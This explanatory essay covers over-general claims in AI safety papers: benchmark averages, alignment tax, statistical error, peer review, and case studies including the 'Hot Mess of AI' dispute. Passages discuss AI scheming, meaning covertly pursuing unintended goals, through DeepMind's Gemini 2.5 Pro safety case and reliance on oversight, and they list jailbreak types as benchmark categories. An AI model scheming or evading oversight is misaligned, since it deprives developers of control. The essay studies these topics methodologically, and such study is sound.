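# Over-general claims in AI safety and alignment papers, and the evidence reviewers should ask for

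## How alignment papers report their results

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Many alignment papers propose a method for making a language model safer, test it, and summarize the results in the abstract. Two claims recur in these abstracts, though the wording varies. The superiority claim is that the method "outperforms all baselines across all benchmarks", and the no-loss claim is that it makes the model safer "without degrading general capabilities".

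In their results sections, alignment papers claim both that a method outperforms others and that it does little harm to the model's other abilities. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports that its safety-training method of the same name "outperforms all baselines" on one model and preserves general capabilities "with negligible loss". *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) reports the best average defence against attacks, with reasoning ability "not significantly degraded". Across AI research as a whole, Oh (2026), in *Position*, counted how many abstracts at major conferences mention "state-of-the-art" performance, meaning the best so far, and found that the share frequently exceeds 30%.

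Reviewers, the researchers who judge papers for a conference, weigh these sentences when deciding whether to recommend acceptance. Other researchers use them to choose a method to build on or try to outperform. Developers use them to choose a safety method for their own models, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers adopt such methods more readily when the methods add little complexity and do little harm to general ability. The programme chairs of ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, say that people outside the field, who cannot check the research, also base policy and business decisions on it.

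### What a method changes and how papers test it

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Most alignment methods are part of this later stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights so that the model imitates example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model uses the same weights for arithmetic, coding and general knowledge, so training aimed at refusals can change those abilities too.

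Papers measure both effects with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A safety benchmark typically holds prompts that ask for harmful help, some plain and some disguised to get past the model's training ("jailbreaks"). Its usual score is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that draw a harmful answer. A general-ability benchmark holds tasks with checkable answers, and its usual score is accuracy. *PolicyAlign* (2026), whose method trains a model to follow a written safety policy, uses five safety benchmarks and three general ones: MMLU-Pro for knowledge, GPQA-Diamond for graduate-level science and MATH500 for mathematics. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced the NSPO method, uses seven of each.

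A score means little alone, so papers compare it with the scores of baselines, which are unmodified models or other methods. *PolicyAlign*, for example, compares its method with the original model, the same model with the safety policy pasted into its instructions, plain SFT, two competing published methods (including NSPO), and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm supplied with the policy. The baselines in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) include simple remedies for lost ability, such as mixing 10,000 general-purpose examples into the safety data or averaging the safety-trained model's weights with the original's.

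### From a table of scores to a sentence

The scores below are invented. They represent a small paper that compares a new safety method with one competing method on two safety benchmarks and three general ones. All scores are percentages, and higher is better. A safety score is the share of prompts the model handled safely. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, a measure of chance variation.

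| Benchmark | Items | Unmodified model | Rival method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 400 | 70.0 (2.3) | 88.0 (1.6) | 92.0 (1.4) |
| Jailbreaks | 200 | 45.0 (3.5) | 79.0 (2.9) | 81.0 (2.8) |
| **Safety mean** | | 57.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Knowledge | 2,000 | 68.0 (1.0) | 66.5 (1.1) | 68.5 (1.0) |
| Mathematics | 500 | 74.0 (2.0) | 70.2 (2.0) | 71.4 (2.0) |
| Coding | 164 | 61.0 (3.8) | 59.1 (3.8) | 62.8 (3.8) |
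| **General mean** | | 67.7 | 65.3 | 67.6 |

This is a per-benchmark table: it gives each method's score on each benchmark separately. The rows in bold hold aggregate scores. An aggregate score is one number that combines several benchmarks, usually their mean. For a method $m$ with score $s_m(d)$ on each of $k$ benchmarks, Oh writes it as

$$\bar{s}_m = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d} s_m(d)$$

and notes that most rankings rest on this number alone. Each benchmark carries equal weight whatever its size, so 164 coding items count for as much as 2,000 knowledge items.

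The abstract reports even less. From this table, an author could write that the new method outperforms the baseline on all five benchmarks, which is true of the printed scores. The author could also write that it does not degrade general capabilities, since the general mean only falls from 67.7 to 67.6. *SafeSteer* bases its claim of no loss on similar averages, which went from 71.68 to 71.39 on one model and from 68.90 to 69.17 on another. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports benchmarks separately for its main model: scores rose 3.48 points on GSM8K (school mathematics), rose 0.51 on GPQA-Diamond and fell 1.30 on MMLU-Pro. Across several models, it summarizes the method as cutting successful attacks "while preserving utility".

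Such sentences deny an alignment tax, or safety tax, which is the loss of general ability caused by making a model safer or better aligned. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as the reference model's mean score over a set of general benchmarks minus the aligned model's mean score over the same set, so a positive result is a loss. In the invented table, the tax is 0.1 points for the new method and 2.4 for the rival. On individual benchmarks, the new method loses 2.6 points in mathematics and gains 0.5 in knowledge and 1.8 in coding.

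Writers disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) makes it part of the definition that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), also a survey, treats the tax as a set of trade-offs that appear under particular training and testing methods. Measurements seem to fit the second view better. When *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) increased the strength of alignment on a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's score fell from 82.2 to 65.5 on GSM8K and by about two points on the knowledge test MMLU, but rose from 56.4 to 61.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

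### Chance variation in a score

If the authors of the invented paper ran everything again, they would get somewhat different numbers, even with nothing about the method changed.

Part of the variation comes from the choice of questions. A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have written, and another sample would have been a little easier or harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. The choice of questions alone gives each count a standard deviation of about 5, so a gap of 2 is very weak evidence that one model is better.

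The model's answers also vary, because a language model normally draws each word at random from a set of likely ones. It may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Averaging over several attempts reduces this noise. Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that, under a simple assumption about question difficulty, two attempts per question cut the total variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half.

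Training also adds randomness. The seed, a number that starts the computer's random choices, determines things such as the order of the training examples, so a new seed yields a slightly different model. The size of this effect varies between projects. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed and found variation between runs roughly twice as large as the error that papers usually quote. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained with five seeds and found a standard deviation of only about 0.003 in the overall score. There is reason for particular caution with safety scores, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprising variance in a safety benchmark after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

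The standard error puts a number on chance variation. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent items it is

$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

The new method's coding score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.628 \times 0.372 / 164}$, or 3.8 points. On the knowledge benchmark, which has twelve times as many items, the standard error is 1.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score and covers the true values compatible with the measurement at that level. For coding, it runs from 55.4 to 70.2.

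The formula covers one trained model and does not measure variation across seeds. It also assumes that the items are independent, which fails when many questions concern the same passage of text; on one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the naive one. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical evaluations were 40 to 60% too small.

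A claim that one method beats another depends on the difference between their scores, which has its own standard error. On harmful requests, the new method leads the rival by 4 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{1.4^2 + 1.6^2}$, or 2.1 points, and an interval from −0.1 to +8.1, which includes zero. But both models were tested on the same 400 prompts. Suppose their results differed on only 36 of them, with the new method alone safe on 26 and the rival alone safe on 10. A paired comparison, which uses the difference on each prompt, reduces the standard error to 1.5 points and gives an interval from +1.1 to +6.9.

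Pairing requires no new data if the answers to each item have been kept, and it can make much smaller gaps detectable. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a real coding benchmark with 164 items, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by at least 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers together reduce this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Adding items also lowers it, but slowly. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, can calculate how many items are needed to detect a given gap. By the usual approximation, an unpaired test would need about 6,300 jailbreak prompts, compared with the invented benchmark's 200, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 79% and 81%.

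Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good. For the paired comparison on harmful requests, it is about 0.007. A high p-value does not show that two methods are equal, because a test with few items can miss real differences. To show that nothing important was lost, researchers need a non-inferiority test, which checks whether any loss is smaller than a margin set in advance.

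A paper that makes many comparisons needs a lower cut-off. Krishnamachari (2026) points out in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* that twenty tests at the 0.05 level will produce one significant result on average, even when there are no real differences. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. If the invented paper compares the new method with its rival on five benchmarks, the cut-off becomes 0.01, and the result on harmful requests is still significant. If it also compares the new method with the unmodified model on all five, there are ten tests, the cut-off becomes 0.005, and the same result is no longer significant. Real papers make far more comparisons. The NSPO paper names eight rival methods and fourteen benchmarks. If every method were run on every benchmark, there would be 112 comparisons and the cut-off would be below 0.0005. Bonferroni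 is strict, and less conservative corrections exist. *evalci* applies its correction to every pair of models tested, including pairs that an author might prefer to leave out.

### How conferences review these papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where other researchers decide which papers to accept. Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), each reviewer writes a summary and an assessment, rates the paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. The authors reply to each review in at most 10,000 characters, and may report new results but not submit a revised paper. After a discussion, a more senior researcher called an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, recommends acceptance or rejection.

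*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, with about three reviews for each. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, about four each. ICML asks area chairs to find four qualified reviewers for every paper. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), by the editors of ACL Rolling Review, which runs reviewing for language-processing conferences, says that the number of good-faith papers now seems to exceed what the system can handle in some cycles.

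Reviewers are unpaid, and some review only because they have submitted papers themselves. *Position* (2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations, notes that they nominally have several weeks. Many leave the work to the end. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports that in one half of the ICLR 2025 records, 59.3% of on-time reviews arrived in the last 72 hours of a 22-day window. There seem to be no good measurements of how long reviewers spend on each paper, but Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a proper review takes two hours. They also note that when NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees, in 2014 and 2021, the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted.

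Reviewers have to check the abstract against the results within those hours. The ICLR chairs say that whether a paper's main claims come with convincing evidence is a mostly objective question, but that answering it can take "a huge amount of work". At NeurIPS the main text can be up to nine pages long, technical appendices do not count towards that limit, and reviewers do not have to read supplementary material. A paper can therefore report its averages in the main text and its per-benchmark scores in an appendix, and a reviewer who wants to compare both with the abstract needs time to read the appendix too.

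## When a claim reaches further than its evidence

A claim is over-general when its scope is wider than the evidence given for it. Scope has four parts. The quantifier is the word for how often the result holds, such as "all", "most" or "consistently". The range is the set of benchmarks, models and conditions the quantifier applies to. The comparison class is the set of rivals the new method supposedly beats or, for a claim of no loss, the model against which the authors measure the loss. The fourth part is the effect size the wording implies.

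Suppose the invented paper states that its method "consistently outperforms existing safety methods for language models". "Consistently" fits the reported scores, but the rest of the claim fits the evidence less well. The authors trained only one language model and compared their method with only one rival. Some of the leads could be due to chance, and "outperforms" without a number could mean a gap of any size. A claim that matched the evidence would say that, with one model, the new method scored 1.2 to 4.0 points higher than one rival on five benchmarks.

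The definition can also be put in symbols. For a new method $a$ and a rival $b$, let the difference on benchmark $d$, with model $m$, under conditions $c$, be

$$\Delta_b(d,m,c) = s_a(d,m,c) - s_b(d,m,c)$$

A superiority claim with the quantifier "all" means that $\Delta_b(d,m,c) > \delta$ for every rival $b$ in the comparison class $B$ and every combination $(d,m,c)$ in the range $R$, where $\delta$ is the smallest lead that the wording implies. With "most", the inequality must hold for more than half of the combinations. In a no-loss claim, $b$ is the unmodified model and the condition is $\Delta_b(d,m,c) > -\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the largest loss that still counts as negligible. The paper reports scores only for smaller sets $B_0$ and $R_0$. Its claim is over-general if the scores don't establish the inequality even for these sets, or if the paper gives no good reason for extending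 the claim from $B_0$ and $R_0$ to $B$ and $R$.

The definition includes the words "good reason" because every general statement in science goes beyond the observed cases. Sampling is one such reason, since it lets a benchmark's items stand for similar questions. But authors choose the benchmarks and models themselves for convenience, for cost or because earlier papers used them, so sampling gives no reason to generalise to other benchmarks or models. A claim about language models in general needs other support, such as results on several deliberately different models, or an explanation of why the method works together with a test of that explanation. How much support is enough is a matter of judgement, so the definition will always have borderline cases.

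### Common wordings

Most stock phrases in abstracts leave at least one part of a claim's scope unspecified. The table gives the narrowest and broadest reasonable readings of each phrase.

| Wording | Weakest reading | Strongest reading |
|---|---|---|
| "consistently outperforms" | Higher on average, or on most benchmarks tested | Higher on every benchmark, model and training run, tested or not |
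| "outperforms all baselines" | Higher average than each method in the table | Better than every published alternative |
| "state of the art" | Best score among the methods compared, in the authors' own set-up | Best result anyone has obtained so far |
| "significantly better" | One p-value below 0.05 | A large difference that matters in use |
| "up to 40% fewer attacks succeed" | A 40% reduction in the single best case | A reduction near 40% in typical cases |
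| "negligible impact on general capabilities" | The mean of a few general benchmarks hardly moved | No ability that users rely on got noticeably worse |
| "without degrading performance" | The authors found no significant drop | The authors showed that there is no meaningful drop |
| "generalizes to unseen attacks" | Also works on an attack type left out of training | Works on any attack, including ones designed to defeat it |
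| "in several settings" | In at least three settings, out of an unstated number | In the typical setting |

Authors can usually defend the weakest reading of a claim from their own tables, but someone who reads only the abstract can't tell that this is the intended reading. SafeSteer, for example, describes a 0.29-point drop in one model's average as "negligible". Many readers would accept the word, but to decide, they need to see the number and know that it is an average.

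A claim with a strong quantifier can be easier to check than one that sounds more modest. A single lower score would refute "higher on all five benchmarks we tested." A reader cannot check "often improves safety" without knowing how many attempts there were and how many succeeded.

### Neighbouring faults

An over-general claim can be true. If other researchers later tried the invented method on twenty models and it beat every known rival, the authors' claim would be true, although they had no grounds for it when they wrote it. A claim can also be accurate on one reading and still mislead. "Does not degrade general capabilities" fairly describes the invented paper's general mean, but it would mislead a developer who needs a model for mathematics. A claim is both over-general and false when the authors write "on every benchmark" and their own table has an exception.

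Researchers can make an over-general claim in good faith and from sound results, so over-generalizing is not in itself fraud, which requires invented or altered results and an intent to deceive. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), a critique of how the field writes its papers, similarly says that a paper can show the habits it criticizes without being a bad paper, and its authors admit to having fallen into them too. A reviewer who objects to the scope of a claim is asking for different wording or more experiments, not accusing anyone of fraud.

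Questionable research practices fall short of fraud but make results look better than they should. Researchers may tune their own method carefully and the competing method hardly at all, train with many seeds and report the best, or try several subsets of a benchmark and keep the one on which they win. Most of these practices distort the results, whereas an over-general claim applies results more broadly than the evidence supports, and a paper can do either without the other. The two overlap when authors leave out unfavourable benchmarks, because readers can't tell from the paper that the claim goes beyond the evidence. Drawing a broad conclusion about "reasoning" from one narrow benchmark is also both a questionable research practice and an over-general claim.

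Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial warrants. A typical case is an abstract that opens with a favourable secondary outcome when the main outcome showed no significant benefit. Spin is a broader category than over-general claims because it includes the order and emphasis of results as well as the scope of claims.

Invalid measurement is a different problem because rewording the claim cannot fix it. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) traces exaggerated performance claims in sciences that use machine learning to errors such as data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. Even a narrow claim such as "The model scored 90% on this benchmark" gives a wrong idea of the model's ability if it had already seen the answers.

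### The dispute over "The Hot Mess of AI"

A dispute in early 2026 is a hard test for the definition, because the critic agreed that the contested sentence was true as worded. The paper compares model sizes instead of methods, but the same four parts apply.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. They might pursue a wrong goal consistently, or they might behave erratically and pursue no goal at all. The work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers generally gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two components:

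$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias comes from mistakes that the model repeats, and variance comes from answers that change between attempts. Error-incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance. At 0, the model errs in the same way every time, and at 1, its errors have no consistent direction. This fraction can rise while the model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large model has 0.05 for each. The large model has a quarter of the total error and varies less, but its error-incoherence is 0.50, compared with 0.25 for the small model.

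In the abstract, Hägele and colleagues write that the effect of model size depends on the experiment, and that "in several settings, larger, more capable models are more incoherent than smaller models". They conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence. RobertM replied in February 2026 on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He called the quoted sentence "technically true" but selective, since "in most experiments, model coherence remained unchanged or increased with size". The paper's figures include results for Qwen3, Gemma3 and Llama3, which are families of language models that come in several sizes.

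| Experiment | Error-incoherence as size or capability increased |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 on MMLU | Fell on easy questions; stayed level or rose on the hardest |
| Qwen3 on GPQA | Rose on the hardest questions |
| Gemma3 on MMLU and GPQA | Rose on the hardest questions; fell on the other four groups, by RobertM's reading |
| Llama3 on MMLU | Did not rise on the hardest questions |
| Llama3 on GPQA | Tended to rise on the hardest questions |
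| Small models trained to imitate an optimization algorithm | Rose |
| Survey of human opinion | Rose with perceived intelligence |

"Several settings" is therefore correct. Whether "most experiments" is also correct depends on what counts as one experiment. In the comments under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors pointed to its summary figure, where two of three panels show incoherence rising with intelligence and the third is mixed. If each group of questions counts as a separate experiment, as in RobertM's count for Gemma3, there are many more cases where incoherence falls.

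The two panels that support the paper are the furthest from ordinary language models. In one, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. In the other, the researchers trained models with at most about 5 million parameters on a mathematical exercise, whereas the largest Qwen3 model they used has 32 billion. For ordinary language models, the rise appears on the hardest questions, and Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy in Qwen3. The contested sentence is not over-general on its weakest reading, but it omits information readers need about how many settings there were and how the direction of the effect depends on question difficulty.

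RobertM also had to change a quantifier in his own post, which originally claimed that coherence increased with size in "almost every experiment". After a commenter objected, he called that wording sloppy and edited it. His revised sentence also gets some of its strength from combining "unchanged" with "increased". The unchanged results support the paper's conclusion just as well, because in those cases scale did not reduce incoherence.

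That conclusion needs very little evidence, because a few settings in which larger models are no more coherent are enough to cast doubt on the idea that scale alone will solve the problem. The forecast in the abstract needs far more. Hägele and colleagues write that their results suggest a future in which AI systems sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The experiments covered multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and toy problems, with models from 2025, while the forecast is about extremely capable future systems. RobertM thought no plausible reading of the experiments justified this step. One author defended it by arguing that trends measured in small systems often continue in large ones, and that such measurements predict better than thought experiments. Another agreed that some of the writing overstated the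 implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Even hedged with "suggests", the forecast seems to be where the paper most clearly goes beyond its evidence.

Part of the argument was about the word "incoherent". RobertM objected that readers would take it in its everyday sense, although a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent under the paper's definition. One author confirmed that the definition treats the broken model this way, and another said that a more precise name would be something like "cross-sample error-consistency". This fault is closer to invalid measurement than to over-generality, since the measure is sound but the name is misleading. Unusually, better wording can fix it.

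Most of the revisions to the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* concern the word "incoherence". The version on ICLR's site uses that word and refers to models becoming more incoherent. The revised abstract uses "error-incoherence" and describes the effect of longer reasoning as more incoherent failures. It keeps the phrase "in several settings" and the forecast. Elsewhere in the revised paper, larger systems are "sometimes" more incoherent in one heading and "often" more incoherent in the figure that summarizes the same results. An author also apologized for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper even though more people would read it. In the edited post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", but a caption below still has "often".

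The abstract's other main finding has held up better, though its quantifier is stronger. Hägele and colleagues report that failures become more incoherent the longer models spend reasoning and acting, across "all tasks and frontier models we measure". The words "we measure" limit the claim to what they tested, and RobertM accepted that they could have honestly reported a result of this kind.

In the appendix, however, the researchers plotted only the multiple-choice safety question sets with noticeable trends, and they mention a few exceptions among the open-ended ones. "All tasks" is therefore true of whole collections of question sets but doubtful for each individual set. Readers may also take the sentence to mean that making a model reason for longer makes its errors less consistent. The researchers tested something close to this on GPQA by raising the reasoning budget, a setting that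 lets a model think for longer. Error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The finding therefore holds for natural differences in reasoning length but does not extend to length that a user requests.

### A diagram with a wider claim than its text

A claim's scope can also change within one document. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, compared the wording of the safety case's main claim in different places.

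The top claim in the document's argument diagram is that a model X in a deployment Y "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text often limits this to "severe harm via scheming", and the abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of it. The diagram's claim is broader because it covers harm by any route and leaves out the uncertainty. It also uses placeholders for the model and deployment, although the evidence concerns particular models in a loosely described internal deployment. Reviewers can't compare a claim's scope with its evidence while a central term is undefined, and the document doesn't define "severe harm". Its reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

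The reviewers understood the diagram's breadth to be intentional rather than careless. DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If the breadth was intentional, the diagram makes a separate, stronger claim than the text, and that claim needs its own evidence about oversight.

Barrett and colleagues also show that the same evidence can support a narrow claim better than a broad one. They judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably match the stealthiest humans on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacks the stealth that would matter in real use.

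### Overstating failure

Claims about what AI systems cannot do can be over-general in the same way. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects examples of language-processing papers that implied current systems were much less capable than they were. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that automatically added text could make reading-comprehension systems answer incorrectly. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original questions and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69 on the same sets. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about deep learning in general, and one award-winning 2020 paper used it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

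Such claims often came from studies of old models. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference track on analysing models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, from 2018. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa reached 96%.

Other authors did not say how the test was built. Some test sets contain only questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero by construction, and similar models will score badly no matter how capable they are.

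The definition covers all of these cases. In each, the evidence was about one model, or about questions chosen to defeat it, but the claim was about a wider range of models or conditions. A claim can be over-general whether it reports good or bad results. Alignment papers can easily make both kinds of claim in one sentence, such as "existing safety methods badly damage general ability, and ours does not". The first half needs evidence about existing methods just as the second half needs evidence about the new one.

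The definition does not cover authors who understate their results. If a method beat ten rivals on thirty benchmarks and its authors wrote only that it "may help in some cases", the claim would be narrower than the evidence. This opposite error withholds useful information from readers, but it needs a different remedy.

Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should name the kind of model that failed, say whether it is much weaker than the best current models, and disclose whether the test was designed to trick it. He deliberately limited this proposal to failures, reasoning that developers are likely to reproduce a success in the next generation of models but unlikely to reproduce a failure. That assumption is reasonable for abilities such as reading comprehension but less safe for alignment methods, because a method that made one model safer has to be applied again to the next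 one and may work differently there. A paper that reports a success for an alignment method should therefore name the model too.

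## Better on average, on most benchmarks, or on every benchmark

"Our method outperforms the baseline across benchmarks" commonly means one of three things: the method has a higher mean score, scores higher on most of the benchmarks, or scores higher on every one. For a single language model under fixed test conditions, the difference defined earlier reduces to $\Delta(d)$, the new method's lead over a rival on benchmark $d$, where $d$ is one of $k$ benchmarks.

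| Reading | Condition |
|---|---|
| Higher mean | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{d} \Delta(d) > 0$ |
| Higher on most benchmarks | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{d} \mathbf{1}[\Delta(d) > 0] > \frac{1}{2}$ |
| Higher on every benchmark | $\min_{d} \Delta(d) > 0$ |

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the expression in the middle row is the share of benchmarks won. A method that wins on every benchmark must also have the higher mean and win on most benchmarks, but neither a higher mean nor a majority of wins guarantees the other.

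### One benchmark can decide the mean

The table below gives fictitious safety scores, in percent, for two methods on eight benchmarks, each with a different kind of jailbreak.

| Benchmark | New method | Rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 93 | 95 | −2 |
| Role-play | 84 | 86 | −2 |
| Translated prompts | 78 | 79 | −1 |
| Long conversations | 71 | 74 | −3 |
| Prompts in code | 88 | 52 | +36 |
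| Persuasion | 80 | 81 | −1 |
| Multi-step tasks | 76 | 75 | +1 |
| Pre-written openings | 69 | 71 | −2 |
| **Mean** | 79.88 | 76.63 | +3.25 |

The new method has the better average score, but the rival scores higher on six of the eight benchmarks. The new method's lead comes entirely from the benchmark of prompts in code, where the rival fails almost half the time. Without that benchmark, the rival would lead by 1.4 points on average. A paper could therefore accurately describe either method as better, depending on whether it compares averages or counts benchmarks.

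A developer might still be right to choose the new method, because attackers can look for the weakest point in a model's defences, and the new method's lowest score is 69, compared with 52 for the rival. But the table does not support the general claim that the new method defends better against jailbreaks. An accurate abstract would say that the new method closes a large gap on prompts in code and loses one to three points on most other attacks. This would also be more useful to the developer than the mean.

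### Three checks on a higher mean

In *Position*, Oh argues that when readers see "state of the art", they expect the best average, a meaningfully large improvement, consistent wins, and the ranking to stay the same after small changes to the set of benchmarks. Oh proposes a simple check for each of the last three expectations.

The check on size uses Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of effect size. It divides the mean lead by the standard deviation of the leads across benchmarks:

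$$d = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta}$$

A comparison fails if $d$ is 0.2 or less, the conventional value for a small effect. The check on consistency uses the share of benchmarks won, and a comparison fails if the method with the higher mean wins on 60% or fewer. The third check uses the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of benchmarks that someone would have to remove to wipe out the lead in the mean:

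$$BP = \frac{1}{k}\min\Big\{|S| : \sum_{d \notin S}\Delta(d) \le 0\Big\}$$

The breakdown point is the fraction of benchmarks that must be removed, starting with the leader's best and continuing in order, before the ranking flips. A comparison fails if this fraction is 0.2 or less.

In the invented table, the share of benchmarks won is 0.25 and the breakdown point is 1/8, or 0.125, so the new method fails both checks. It passes the check on effect size, because the leads have a standard deviation of 13.3 and $d$ is 0.24. However, if a method wins on one benchmark and ties on all the others, $d$ equals $1/\sqrt{k}$ however large the win is, and this exceeds 0.2 whenever there are fewer than 25 benchmarks. PolicyAlign uses eight benchmarks and NSPO uses fourteen, so for papers like these the effect size alone would not expose a single outlier. It also doesn't measure practical importance, since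 a method that led by exactly 0.1 points on every benchmark would have an infinite $d$.

Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards, using results available by the end of 2025. He compared every pair among the top 20 models on each leaderboard, or among 14 models for time-series forecasting, for a total of 1,702 pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model with the higher mean failed each check.

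| Leaderboard | Tasks | Effect size | Share won | Breakdown point | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language models) | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 |
| TabArena, regression (data tables) | 13 | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 |
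| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (forecasting) | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 |

Across all the pairs, 52% failed at least one check, which agrees with the abstract's "more than half". The rate is lower for language models, at 39% and 44%. The ten leaderboards come from only seven projects, because Oh split TabArena by type of task and scored TSFM-Bench in two ways. None of the leaderboards measures safety, and most entries are whole models, not alignment methods applied to the same model. The results therefore show that a lead in the mean is often fragile, but not how often alignment papers overstate one.

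The two rows for TSFM-Bench show the effect of outliers particularly well because they cover the same models and data. Squaring the errors raises the failure rate from 62% to 75%, because it gives the largest errors more weight, so one unusual dataset can dominate the average.

Among language models, the one with the higher mean usually also wins on most tasks, but about one comparison in six or seven is an exception. Oh's consistency check, when run with a cut-off of 50%, identifies the pairs where the model with the higher mean won on no more than half of the tasks. These made up 15% of pairs on HELM MMLU, 16% on LiveBench and 45% on TSFM-Bench with squared error.

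Leads are least reliable near the top of the ranking, where authors are most likely to claim the state of the art. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top 10 models failed at least one check, compared with 20% among the top 60. The top two models differed by only 0.07 percentage points in mean accuracy.

Oh's results show that testing on more tasks doesn't guarantee a robust lead. He drew smaller sets from the 57 subjects in HELM MMLU and found a failure rate of 30% with 7 subjects and 39% with all 57. He attributes this to tasks in one benchmark often sharing sources and design choices, so that an extra task adds less independent evidence than it seems to. But part of the rise probably comes from the checks themselves, because with few tasks, chance alone can produce a respectable effect size. If the gap between two equally good models varied independently and normally from task to task,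 the model that happened to be ahead would pass the effect-size check about 62% of the time with 7 tasks, but only about 14% of the time with 57. Oh's results are therefore weaker evidence for the further claim that extra tasks are uninformative.

### Objections to the checks

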